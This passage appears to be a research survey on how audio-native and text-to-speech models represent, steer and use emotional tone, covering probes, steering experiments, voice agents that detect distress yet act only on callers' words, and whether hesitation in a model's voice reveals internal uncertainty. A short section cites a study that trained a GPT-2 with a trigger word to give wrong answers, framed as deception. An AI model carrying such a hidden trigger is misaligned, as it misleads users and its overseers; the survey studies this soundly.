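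Steering all six features worked slightly better than steering the single averaged direction. Twenty listeners rated how well the speech expressed the right emotion, giving it 3.22 out of 5 with the six features, 3.10 with the averaged direction and 1.82 with six random features. When Du and colleagues trained a dictionary with 10,240 features instead of 4,096, emotion was spread over more of them, so the number six reflects the experiment more than the model. The evidence is still consistent with an emotion being a combination of changes in pitch, loudness and other properties.

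### Which stage sets the tone

Wang, Tan and colleagues gave an emotional reference recording to either the language model or the flow-matching stage of CosyVoice2, and a neutral recording to the other. They compared the readings of each line using a score that is 1 when two pitch or loudness curves are identical. Loudness curves for different emotions scored 0.31 when the language model received the emotional recording and 0.74 when the flow-matching stage did. For pitch, the scores were 0.11 and 0.31. They concluded that the language model is the main source of emotional prosody. But they report no baseline for how much two neutral readings differ, and random sampling in the language model may account for part of the gap.

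Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, compared the hidden states of the same two stages. They tested probes that classified the states into five emotions, first on speakers from the probes' training data and then on new speakers.

| Measure | Language model | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, familiar speakers | 80% | 89% |
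| Best accuracy, new speakers | 71% | 62% |
| Average gap across layers | 8 points | 32 points |
| Extra dimensions when emotions are pooled | +0.84 | −1.48 |

The flow-matching stage contains plenty of information about emotion, but in a form tied to the speaker. The last row shows the estimated number of independent ways the hidden states vary around a typical point for all emotions together, minus the average for single emotions. A positive number suggests that different emotions vary in different directions, which should make them easier to control separately. The paper calls the language model's emotion subspace low-dimensional, but its overall estimate was about 28 dimensions, compared with 13 for flow matching, so "cleaner" describes the subspace better than "smaller".

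Steering gave a similar result. On one collection, strong steering of the flow-matching stage lowered the similarity to the original speaker from 0.871 to 0.807, while strong steering of the language model left it at 0.870. Steering the language model had a less consistent advantage in controlling blends of emotions. Wang, Bailey and Dang found it better on both of their test collections, but *CoCoEmo* also reports a medium flow-matching setting that matched it on one. When both stages were steered at the highest setting, more than 20 percent of words were misrecognized.

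*DUET* (Zhang, Cao and Wu, 2026) found less entanglement between emotion and speaker in F5-TTS, a flow-matching system. The cosine between the emotion and speaker directions was 0.029, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two papers may not disagree, because they used different systems and different tests. A network that handles more of the prosody may also need a clearer representation of emotion than one that receives finished audio tokens.

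### Recorded speech and generated speech

*DUET* also shows that steering directions computed from recordings can differ from the ones a network uses when generating speech. Zhang and colleagues computed each emotion direction twice, once from recorded speech passed through the network and once from hidden states captured during generation. In Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS, which generate from text alone, the two versions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.03. Two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the recordings gave almost no information about the direction the network used when generating. In F5-TTS, which takes reference speech as input, the two versions aligned well.

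Audio-native models also take in speech, so they may behave more like F5-TTS, but that needs testing. It remains possible that a probe trained on recordings would detect "cheerful" in a voice the model receives but miss it in the model's own speech. The labels for the generated speech are also a weakness in the comparison, because they came from emotion2vec.

### Steering audio-native models

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio to repeat neutral sentences with a given emotion. They looked for neurons (the individual units in a layer) that were active more often in successful attempts at one emotion than at any other. They then doubled the output of the top 0.5 percent.

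Amplifying neurons chosen for the requested emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone raised the share of replies with that emotion by 4.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 25.1 percent. Amplifying neurons chosen for a different emotion added only 0.3 points. Twenty listeners preferred the altered version in 62 percent of comparisons and the original in 27 percent. Repeating the whole procedure in the speech head changed the emotion by only 0.1 points. Like the text-to-speech results, these results place the useful controls before the final stages of sound production. However, emotion2vec detected no improvement in MiniCPM-o, so the effect was not general.

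The intervention in Qwen2.5-Omni also increased word errors from 19.0 to 29.7 percent. Zhao and colleagues counted these errors in the model's text output, not in a transcript of its audio, so the intervention changed the words the backbone produced. Some of the added emotion may therefore have come from the voice matching the new wording. A weaker intervention kept word errors at 20.7 percent but improved the emotion by only 2 points. The same neurons seem to affect both wording and tone, so the result only weakly supports a separate store of vocal emotion.

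*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) controlled the words more tightly by forcing 720 neutral sentences through Moshi's inner monologue. To compute the directions, Kuli inserted emotional recordings into Moshi's output stream, as though Moshi were speaking them. A probe on the resulting hidden states identified the emotion of new speakers with up to 61 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Steering was much less reliable. The table shows emotion2vec's average probabilities, with human recordings of the requested emotion for comparison.

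| Requested emotion | Requested emotion detected | "Happy" detected | Human recordings | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.163 | – | 24.3% |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.448 | 51.4% |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.633 | 61.8% |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 32.2% |
| Surprised | 0.136 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 71.5% |

Speech steered toward anger or surprise scored higher on average for "happy" than for the requested emotion. The similarity between the directions helps explain this. When Kuli computed the angry direction from two separate groups of speakers, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between angry and surprised. The sad direction was much less similar to the others. Removing half of what the directions had in common raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29 and halved the happy score, but removing all of it left almost no anger.

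Moshi's hidden states thus contain distinctions that this kind of steering can't use. Part of the difficulty is in Moshi's output, which kept only 40 percent of the anger score when Moshi merely reproduced angry recordings. Given the *DUET* result, inserted recordings may also have put Moshi into states it rarely reaches on its own. Kuli tested a compressed version of one model and used no human listeners, so the failures may be less severe in other models.

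Random directions of the same size barely changed the emotion or the word errors, so the emotion directions had specific effects. But all four emotion directions also made the speech harder to recognize, even though the intended text was fixed. In Moshi, at least, these directions don't cleanly separate tone from pronunciation.

### What steering can't explain

If adding a "happy" direction makes a model's condolence sound bright, the direction can change the voice, but it may have played no part when the model produced a bright condolence by itself. A cheerful preset voice, a careless style prompt or an unlucky choice of audio tokens could also have caused that. Removing a component is more informative than adding one. Zhao and colleagues found that silencing their neurons weakened emotions the model had been told to express, but this finding did not cover mismatches that arose unprompted.

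To investigate a natural mismatch, a researcher could have a model speak the same condolence hundreds of times and ask listeners to pick out the versions that sound bright. If the hidden states in those versions were further along the happy direction than in the others before the voices began to differ, that shift would be a plausible cause. The researcher could then subtract the excess and generate the speech again with the same random numbers. If the brightness disappeared more often than after an equally large change in a random direction, the happy direction probably contributed to the mismatch.

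## What models hear in a voice but do not act on

A model often has to take the user's tone into account to reply in the right tone. Suppose a user says "It's fine, he was only a dog" in a breaking voice, and the assistant answers brightly, "Glad to hear it!" The assistant may not have detected the distress, or it may have detected it but not used it in the reply. A better audio encoder could fix the first problem but not the second.

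Most experiments that separate these faults have measured models' decisions or text answers, not the sound of their spoken replies. They show directly whether the user's tone affects what a model does or writes, but give only indirect evidence of what shapes its voice.

### Decisions that follow the words

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the Plus and Flash versions of Qwen3.5-Omni. Each system had to make a decision during a phone call in which the caller's voice contradicted their words.

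- A 911 dispatcher returns a dropped call. The caller insists that everything is fine while crying, so the dispatcher should arrange a safety check.
- A bank's fraud officer asks about a transfer of $8,400. The caller authorizes it in a frightened voice, which can be a sign of coercion, so the officer should escalate the case.
- A community center's recruiter asks for help with a food drive. The caller agrees in a mocking voice, so the recruiter shouldn't sign them up.

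Each caller began with fixed opening words, GPT-5.5 wrote the rest of their lines, and text-to-speech software voiced them. In control calls, the caller spoke the same opening words calmly or sincerely. Each system took five calls for each combination of scenario and delivery, for a total of 120.

The systems did what the words called for in 59 of the 60 calls in which words and voice conflicted. The exception was one call in which GPT Realtime 2 did not approve the frightened caller's transfer. The systems also followed the words in all 60 control calls, where the voice gave no reason to do anything else. Every system enrolled every sarcastic caller, although the recruiter's prompt included an instruction to listen for whether the caller's agreement matched their actual willingness.

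Three of the systems could identify the same deliveries when asked. The researchers played each opening clip 20 times and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus answered yes every time for the emotional clips and never for the controls. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also detected the emotions reliably, with some false alarms. A text model given only the words never answered yes for distress or fear, but answered yes 5 times out of 20 for sarcasm.

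Qwen3.5-Omni Flash made the same decisions as the others but couldn't reliably identify the deliveries. It labelled both the frightened and the calm clip "frightened" every time, and it labelled the sincere clip "sarcastic" more often than it did the sarcastic clip. No one could have told from the decisions alone that it perceived the deliveries poorly, while the other systems detected them but didn't use them.

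The samples are small. The 60 conflicting calls started from only three recordings, so the repeated runs mostly measure random variation within each system. A direct question about fear may also make fear easier to detect than it is in the middle of a bank call. But all five human listeners identified the intended delivery in every emotional clip, so the cues were clearly audible.

Instructions to use the caller's voice helped mainly in the bank scenario. The "attend" instruction told the system to pay close attention to how the customer sounded. The "override" instruction added that the system should not approve the transfer based on the words alone if the tone suggested pressure. The table shows how many of five transfers each system held back.

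| System | Frightened, no instruction | Frightened, attend | Calm, attend | Frightened, override | Calm, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The attend instruction made GPT Realtime 2 more cautious with all callers, regardless of how they sounded. The override instruction did make the systems treat frightened and calm callers differently, but in the 911 scenario they still kept the line open in only one of 20 calls with a crying caller. They mentioned the caller's distress more often, which suggests that they could detect it during the call and still hang up, though the instruction itself had mentioned distress.

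Perception also varied by property, so a developer can't assume that a model that detects one property of a voice will detect another. When speakers with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, Qwen3.5-Omni Plus usually identified the Indian, Australian and French accents, while the other systems mostly named the country in the passage. But when older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child, Qwen3.5-Omni Plus estimated a child's age in 38 of 40 runs.

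### Teaching a model to use what it detects

*ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) found a similar gap in a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering. The model correctly answered about 53 percent of multiple-choice questions about vocal cues. But when a question about something risky, such as using a kitchen knife, was asked in a child's voice, it adapted its reply to the child only 6 percent of the time. Across several kinds of cue, it adapted 14.6 percent of its replies, or 29.0 percent when it was prompted to consider how the speaker sounded.

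The researchers then trained the model to behave as if the reminder were always there. The model wrote a reply without the reminder, and at each token, training moved its next-token probabilities toward those it would give with the reminder. After training, the model adapted 40.3 percent of its replies when given no reminder.

Two details suggest that the training improved the model's use of cues more than its perception. Its score on the multiple-choice questions about perceiving vocal cues stayed at 53 percent. Although the training examples involved only children's voices and children in the background, the share of replies adapted to the speaker's emotion rose from 0 to 56 percent. The model's perception was still far from perfect, which probably explains some of the remaining failures.

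*Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a model write out its reasoning can improve its perception of vocal cues without ensuring that it uses them to plan its reply.

### Perception, interpretation and use

When a model fails to respond to a user's tone, its behaviour alone can't show where inside the model the fault occurred. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three faults. In a perception failure, the audio encoder doesn't preserve the difference between emotions, such as a happy and a sad voice. In an interpretation failure, the difference reaches the language model, but the model represents the wrong emotion. In a use failure, the language model represents the right emotion but doesn't express it in its answer.

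They looked for these faults in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, using only the models' text answers. One set of recordings contained questions and statements with almost the same words, such as "He is on the lilo" spoken with and without a questioning intonation. In two others, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors spoke sentences with different emotions. The tests had three levels.

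1. Probes tested whether the encoder's output distinguished the deliveries. They also tested the output of the projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process.
2. A method called the logit lens applied the model's own output layer to hidden states in earlier layers. This shows which word the model would favour if it had to answer at that point.
3. The researchers compared the model's answers with the audio, with only a transcript, and with a transcript plus a written description of the delivery.

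The last step gives a measure of how much the audio helped:

recovery = (audio − transcript only) / (transcript with description − transcript only)

Each term is the share of relevant clips that the model labelled correctly. A recovery of 100 percent means hearing the delivery helped as much as reading a description of it. The table marks cases where the logit lens did not clearly show the right category.

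| Recordings | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 36% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| CREMA-D emotions | 48% | 23% (unclear) | 92% | excluded |
| VESUS emotions | 24% (unclear) | 16% (unclear) | 43% | 59% |

The right category was readable in eight of the 11 cases, and the model underused it in seven of those. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D, where the audio helped almost as much as the description. Phi-4's encoder had already lost much of the emotional information, so its two unclear cases were perception failures. Peng and Nuchged excluded DeSTA2.5-Audio from CREMA-D because its training data included those recordings.

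In the most striking case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip. Some of what the researchers call underuse could be a strong bias toward one answer rather than a sign that the model discarded the melody. Suppose the model's score for "question" minus its score for "statement" were −1 for every question and −3 for every statement. The difference would be higher for questions, but the model would still answer "statement" every time because both values are negative.

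### Changing the answer from inside

Peng and Nuchged used activation steering to test whether these hidden states affect the answer. They added a direction pointing from one delivery toward the other in a late layer, at the position where the answer begins. This shifted the answer as expected in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. On CREMA-D, strong enough steering raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognized from 37 percent to 100 percent.

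The researchers also replaced a clip's hidden state with one from a matching clip that had the opposite delivery. On VESUS, the answer shifted as predicted in all 16 of these tests. Changing 33 to 102 sparse autoencoder features was enough to produce the intended answer for nearly every clip in 17 of the 18 combinations.

These interventions are weaker evidence than they may seem that the models ignored a signal. The researchers acknowledge that strong pushes also made the models label some neutral clips angry, so the push favoured one answer instead of restoring the models' ability to tell the voices apart. In a late layer, adding a direction that the output layer maps to "angry" should also make that answer more likely whether or not the model had been ignoring anger. The better evidence that the models underuse vocal cues is that their hidden states differed between the deliveries before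 any intervention.

### From encoder to answer

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced seven speaking styles, including sad, whispering and laughing, from the encoder to the answer. Four speakers recorded the same sentences in different styles, and the researchers tested each probe on a speaker it hadn't been trained on. At their best, probes on the encoders identified the style 82 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Even Whisper, which was trained only to transcribe and translate speech, reached 83 percent.

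When asked to describe the speaker's tone, the other three models named the right style only 20 to 54 percent of the time. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the probes had learned the seven labels, while the models answered in their own words. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni often described sad speech as sleepy, which counted as wrong even though the model had apparently detected the low energy.

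The researchers also measured whether an answer depended more on the sentence or the style. Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. With t for the tone the model reported, x for the sentence and e for the actual style, the leakage ratio is

leakage = NMI(t, x) / [NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)]

A ratio near 1 means the reported tone depends on the words, and a ratio near 0 means it depends on the voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the two NMI values were 0.2335 and 0.0056, so the ratio was 0.2335 / 0.2391, or about 0.98. When a speaker said "Go to hell!" in seven styles, Qwen2-Audio described six of them as angry or disgusted.

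The ratio is biased toward the words because there are many more sentences than styles. The researchers therefore also calculated it after sorting the sentences into seven groups by content.

| Model | Best encoder probe | Probe on last layer | Correct answers | Leakage ratio | Ratio with seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 19.7% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 22.6% | 0.84 | 0.32 |
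| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 53.7% | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The order of the models stays the same, but Chroma moves from relying mostly on the words to relying mostly on the voice. The paper's division of models into "content driven" and "acoustic driven" is therefore reliable for the two Qwen models but not for Chroma.

### Does learning to speak make the difference?

The table shows that a probe can read the speaking style through to Qwen2-Audio's last layer, although the model hardly uses it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the style becomes less readable across the layers, yet the model gives the right answer almost three times as often. A probe's ability to read a property is evidently a poor guide to whether the model will use it.

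Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni to speech training. The two models have similar encoders and language models, but Qwen2-Audio was trained to produce only text, while Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which they say encouraged it to track style. However, their probes rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which speech training preserves more information about style. At most, speech training could have taught Qwen2.5-Omni to use that information better.

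The two models also differ in ways other than whether they speak. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the newer model started from a newer language model, and one stage of its training added 300 billion tokens of audio-related data and 100 billion of video with audio. Any of this could have improved its descriptions of tone. Its speech head, the Talker, had three training stages of its own. The report describes the Thinker and the Talker as jointly trained but doesn't specify how much learning to speak changed the Thinker, which wrote the answers that Koduru and colleagues scored.

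The same report gives Qwen2-Audio 0.553 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.570 on emotion recognition in lines from *Friends*. The difference is surprisingly small if only one of them uses the voice, but the wording of the lines may have helped both.

Other models don't fit the explanation well either. Chroma also generates speech, but it was right only slightly more often than Qwen2-Audio. Koduru and colleagues argue that information about style never reaches the part of Chroma that writes the text. They infer this from a similarity score close to 1 between that part's hidden states for different styles. But the score was also close to 1 in Whisper, where a probe could still identify the style.

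Learning to speak seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to use tone. In Peng and Nuchged's tests, Audio Flamingo 3, which answered in text, made better use of emotion than Qwen2.5-Omni did. All four commercial systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested can speak, but they followed the words rather than the tone.

Direct training on tone is a plausible alternative explanation. *SpeechSense* (2026) reports that training on labels that depend on how a sentence sounds raised the accuracy of audio language models by up to 50 percentage points. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), a model that received information about prosody but was not trained on tasks involving it did substantially worse than the trained version. *EmotionThinker* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni lacked fine-grained perception of prosody and had to be trained on it before being taught to reason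 about emotion.

A weaker version of the training-to-speak explanation has some support. *ProsodyLM* (2025) trained a model on audiobooks, using tokens that describe each word's prosody. The researchers then gave the model a recording followed by the written words "He/She emphasized" and a blank, and measured how much stressing a word in the recording raised its probability of filling the blank. *TASTE2* (2026) cites this work as evidence that sensitivity to emotion and emphasis can emerge without instructions to listen for them. Learning to predict how speech continues may therefore help a model use prosody, at least when prosody has its own tokens.

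A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on the same recordings and the same questions about tone, and teach only one of them to speak. If the speaking copy's written answers followed the voice more closely, learning to speak would be the likely reason.

### Working in text

Words may dominate partly because audio models convert much of what they receive into something like text. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, proposes that a speech model should behave like a cascaded system whenever the transcript contains everything the task requires. With A for the user's audio, T for its transcript and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

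I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

The news topic of a headline satisfies this condition, but the emotion in a voice usually doesn't. Billa tested the idea by comparing speech models with cascaded systems built on the same language models, since systems with different language models could disagree for reasons unrelated to sound.

On news topics, Ultravox, an open speech model, behaved almost exactly like its cascaded counterpart. Their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Agreement fell to about 0.5 on emotion and sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts, but access to the sound didn't make Ultravox more accurate. It identified 39.8 percent of emotions in lines from *Friends*, compared with 51.8 percent for the strongest cascaded system. Gemini 2.0 Flash did benefit from access to the sound on sarcasm, where it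 scored 68.1 percent and that cascaded system scored 60.0 percent.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascaded counterpart, although Koduru and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio's descriptions of tone depended almost entirely on the words. Both findings can be true because a model can rely on the words and still interpret them differently from a text model.

Billa also erased the directions in the hidden states that predicted text, and the accuracy of both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio fell to nearly zero on every task. Erasing random directions did far less damage on news topics. But two of the tasks had only two possible answers each, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The models must have stopped giving usable answers, so the erasure damaged more than their understanding of the user. The evidence that they ignore pitch and loudness is also uncertain. Erasing those two properties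 lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 percentage points, but erasing random directions lowered it by about 22.

Unlike Billa's models, which answer in text, the models in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) continue speech with more speech. They were trained on sequences that switched between text and audio tokens, but never on transcribing speech. In a model based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens mostly produced audio tokens in the first few layers, text tokens in the middle layers and audio tokens again at the end.

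The text the lens decoded from the middle layers often matched what the speaker was saying. For 62 percent of spoken words, the correct word was among the lens's ten most likely tokens in at least one layer. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" also appeared in the middle layers, although no one had said it. The effect was strong only in models that started as text models and were then trained on mixed sequences. Without the mixed sequences, the share of words matched was below 4 percent.

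One hidden state can represent both a word and the tone of voice, so being able to read the word from it doesn't mean that the tone has been lost. Sternberg and colleagues didn't test how the text-like stage affects a model's handling of sound, and they don't claim that the model depends on the words they could read.

The user's tone might also affect a reply's voice without affecting its words. Qwen3-Omni's Talker also receives features of the user's audio, so the model could speak more softly to a grieving user even if its words didn't reflect the grief. Koduru and colleagues leave open whether Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma use the user's style when they speak. A researcher could test this with the 911 scenario, in which all four systems, without extra instructions, ended the call whether the caller was crying or calm. The researcher could have each system speak the same closing sentence to both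 callers and measure whether its voice differed.

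## Whether a mismatch reveals the model's internal state

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers, "It's Sydney, no question." The answer is wrong (the capital is Canberra). The wording is confident, but the assistant pauses before "Sydney" and its pitch rises at the end, as in a question. A listener might conclude from its voice that the model was guessing.

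That inference comes naturally because hesitation often indicates doubt in people. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) summarizes research showing that unsure speakers typically take longer to respond, pause more, speak more slowly and end on a rising pitch. The paper also separates uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from countable events such as "um". A researcher can easily count a model's pauses, but finding out whether they correspond to any internal state is much harder.

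### Four explanations of a hesitant wrong answer

The pause may reflect something inside the model that its words leave out. The hidden states might contain a sign that "Sydney" was a weak guess, and the speech head might turn that sign into a pause. If so, the model should hesitate more over wrong answers than right ones, even when the words are the same and every user asks in the same voice.

The pause may instead be a speech head error, since an unlucky draw of audio tokens can add a silence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) lists misplaced pauses and redundant silences among the errors of text-to-speech systems. If so, the pause should usually disappear when the model speaks the same reply again. Right answers should also contain as many stray pauses as wrong answers with similar wording. The wording has to be similar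 because an answer with an obscure name may be more likely both to cause speech errors and to be wrong.

The voice may instead have responded to the user's audio, which some speech heads, such as SASLM's, receive. A halting question might then get a halting reply. If so, the voice should hesitate after any halting question, including those the model answers correctly, and stay steady when the user types the same question. This could also create a misleading link between hesitation and errors, since users probably sound less sure when they ask about obscure subjects, where models make more mistakes.

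Finally, the model may have imitated a pattern in its training speech. People in recordings may pause before unfamiliar names, or answer quiz questions with a rising pitch. A speech head that learned these habits would reproduce them in similar sentences, whether or not what it said was correct. Text models can also write hesitations without being in doubt. In *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), a study of models that play human callers, gpt-4o-mini began a line with "Uh, are you sure about that?" when its prompt asked for occasional hesitations. A speech head could learn silent pauses in much the same way, though a transcript would not show them as it would the "uh".

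Delivery can imitate human speech and still reflect the model's internal state. Suppose the people in the training recordings paused before words that were hard to predict. The backbone's hidden states contain information about how predictable the next word is, so the speech head could learn to pause whenever the backbone's prediction is uncertain. Those pauses would be copied from human speech, but they would also carry information about the model. Delivery reveals something about the model's state if it changes with that state when the words stay the same.

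### The case for an internal state

The best argument that the voice reflects an internal state begins with the speech head, which in a model such as Qwen2.5-Omni reads the backbone's hidden states as well as the text. The speech software in a strict cascaded system receives only the text. Training may also constrain the words more tightly than the tone, because developers mostly grade and safety-test the text of a reply. A model trained to give confident answers could therefore lose the signs of doubt in its wording but keep them in its voice.

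This argument requires hidden states to contain information that the words omit, and experiments on text models show that they can. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answer 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence as a percentage. The model was right 57 percent of the time but gave near-maximum confidence 98 percent of the time. Cacioli then scored different signals on how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect.

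| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model stated | 0.554 |
| Uncertainty in its choice of the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.837 |

The hidden states thus contained a fairly good indication of which answers were wrong, and the stated confidence contained almost none.

Hidden states can also differ when the words are identical. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained one version of GPT-2 to answer questions correctly but give wrong answers after a trigger word, and another to give only wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the first version's hidden states were more complex. The share of their variation outside the eight main directions was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high.

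Nyoma interprets the difference as a sign of deception. That interpretation may be too strong, because the two versions had different training and only one received the trigger word. In a larger model, the same measure also rose when the model was honestly mistaken. But the experiment shows that two models can produce the same false sentence from very different internal states.

Neither experiment involved a voice, so the argument still lacks evidence that a speech head uses such information. Much of the speech the head learns to imitate comes from actors or synthesizers reading a script, and their pauses may have little to do with the backbone's uncertainty.

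Some designs also largely prevent the internal states that produce the words from affecting the delivery. Qwen3-Omni's speech head no longer receives the hidden states for the text of the reply, and GPT-Live-1 receives a text model's answers only as strings.

### Leakage in people

The idea that a hidden state shows in the least controlled channel has a well-known human version. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed that the face, hands and feet differ in how much they can express, largely for anatomical reasons. People who are hiding something mostly monitor their words and faces, so their feet and legs may give them away. Ekman and Friesen called a movement leakage if it reveals the hidden information, and a deception clue if it only suggests that the person is hiding something.

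The face didn't fit neatly into this scheme. People control it closely, but it can also express a great deal, so Ekman and Friesen described it as equipped to "lie the most and leak the most", a line that Ekman (1988) later quoted. In an audio-native model, the words would correspond to the well-controlled channel and the tone to the feet. But the 1969 hypothesis was about the body, so applying it to the voice already extends it.

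The later *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying and found that many had little or no link to it. Liars sounded more tense, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). If tension is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen liar would sound tenser than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

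Even the small effects may be overestimated. *Lessons From Pinocchio* argues that publication bias and small studies have greatly inflated many published estimates. The Paul Ekman Group's *How the voice can betray lies* warns that a raised pitch alone is not a sign of deceit, because fear, anger or excitement can also cause it.

Listeners may still draw strong conclusions from a voice. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A hesitant assistant may therefore seem dishonest to users, whatever caused the hesitation.

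The comparison between people and models fails in several ways. People's vocal cues to lying seem to come partly from the stress of trying not to get caught. In DePaulo and colleagues' data, liars spoke at a higher pitch than truth-tellers when they were motivated to succeed (d = 0.59), but not reliably so when they had little at stake. Stress can tighten the muscles that control a person's voice. A model has no such muscles, so any link between its states and its pitch must come from its design or training.

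A model that says "Sydney" may also be mistaken rather than lying. Its voice could still reflect uncertainty, but that would be more like a person sounding doubtful than a liar revealing the lie.

Weak cues in humans are not strong evidence against a signal in models, either. People differ in how they sound when they lie, but a given model uses the same network in every conversation. If training happened to link uncertainty to pauses, that link might be more consistent than any cue in human speech. Researchers can also have a model answer the same question hundreds of times and read its hidden states, which they can't do with a person.

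### Swapping the hidden states

The decisive experiment is to keep the transcript fixed, change the hidden states that reach the speech head, and measure the delivery. The voice model in Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duopra*, has a suitable design. For each token of the reply, its speech head receives

input = e(token) + P(h) / ‖P(h)‖

Here e(token) represents the token, h is the backbone's hidden state, and P is a projector, a small network that converts h into a form the speech head can use. Dividing by the length of P(h) keeps the hidden state's contribution the same size for every token. A researcher can therefore replace h without changing the words.

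1. Find answers that are right for one question and wrong for another. "It's Sydney" is right if the user asks which Australian city hosted the 2000 Olympics, and wrong if the user asks for the capital.
2. Ask both questions in the same neutral voice. Keep the pairs in which the model gives the same words by itself, and save its hidden states.
3. Generate the wrong answer's speech again with the hidden states from the right answer. Keep the text, the voice, the random numbers and any direct input from the user's audio the same. Then swap in the other direction.
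4. Measure the pause before "Sydney", the pace and the final pitch.
5. Hold each set of hidden states fixed and generate the speech many times with new random numbers.

The explanations predict different results.

| Cause of the hesitation | Swapping the hidden states | Resampling with the states fixed | Changing the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Hesitation moves with the states | Hesitation recurs | Little change |
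| Speech-head error | No consistent change | Hesitation mostly disappears | No consistent change |
| User's audio | Little change if both questions sound alike | Hesitation recurs | Hesitation follows the user |
| Pattern tied to the words | Little change | Hesitation recurs | Little change |

Resampling also shows how much of the variation comes from chance. If D is the length of the pause and everything except the hidden states and the random numbers is fixed, then

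Var(D) = Var(E[D | h]) + E[Var(D | h)]

The first term is the variation associated with the hidden states, and the second is the variation that remains when the states are fixed. Suppose the pause averages 300 milliseconds for the wrong answer's states and 220 for the right answer's, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds for each. With equal numbers of recordings, the first term is 40² = 1,600 and the second is 100² = 10,000, so the states account for about 14 percent of the variation. About 25 recordings for each set of states would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

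One pair of questions would not be enough, because the hidden states also reflect the subject. The model might just speak more briskly about the Olympics, for example. The researcher would need hundreds of pairs, and control swaps between two right answers with the same words.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) handles the problem differently in text models, by swapping hidden states between correct and hallucinated answers to the same prompt, in both directions. Its controls test whether a state from a correct answer to another prompt, or any different state, would have the same effect. A speech experiment couldn't copy this design exactly, because the correct and hallucinated answers have different words.

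Swapping hidden states can also give misleading results. Peng and Nuchged did this in models that answer questions about voices. As a control, they replaced the state in an early layer at the position where the answer begins, which had almost no effect, as intended. But replacing the states at every position in a later layer sometimes moved the answer in the opposite direction from what they expected. An experiment on delivery could have the same problem, because speech depends on states at many positions.

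### The closest existing experiments

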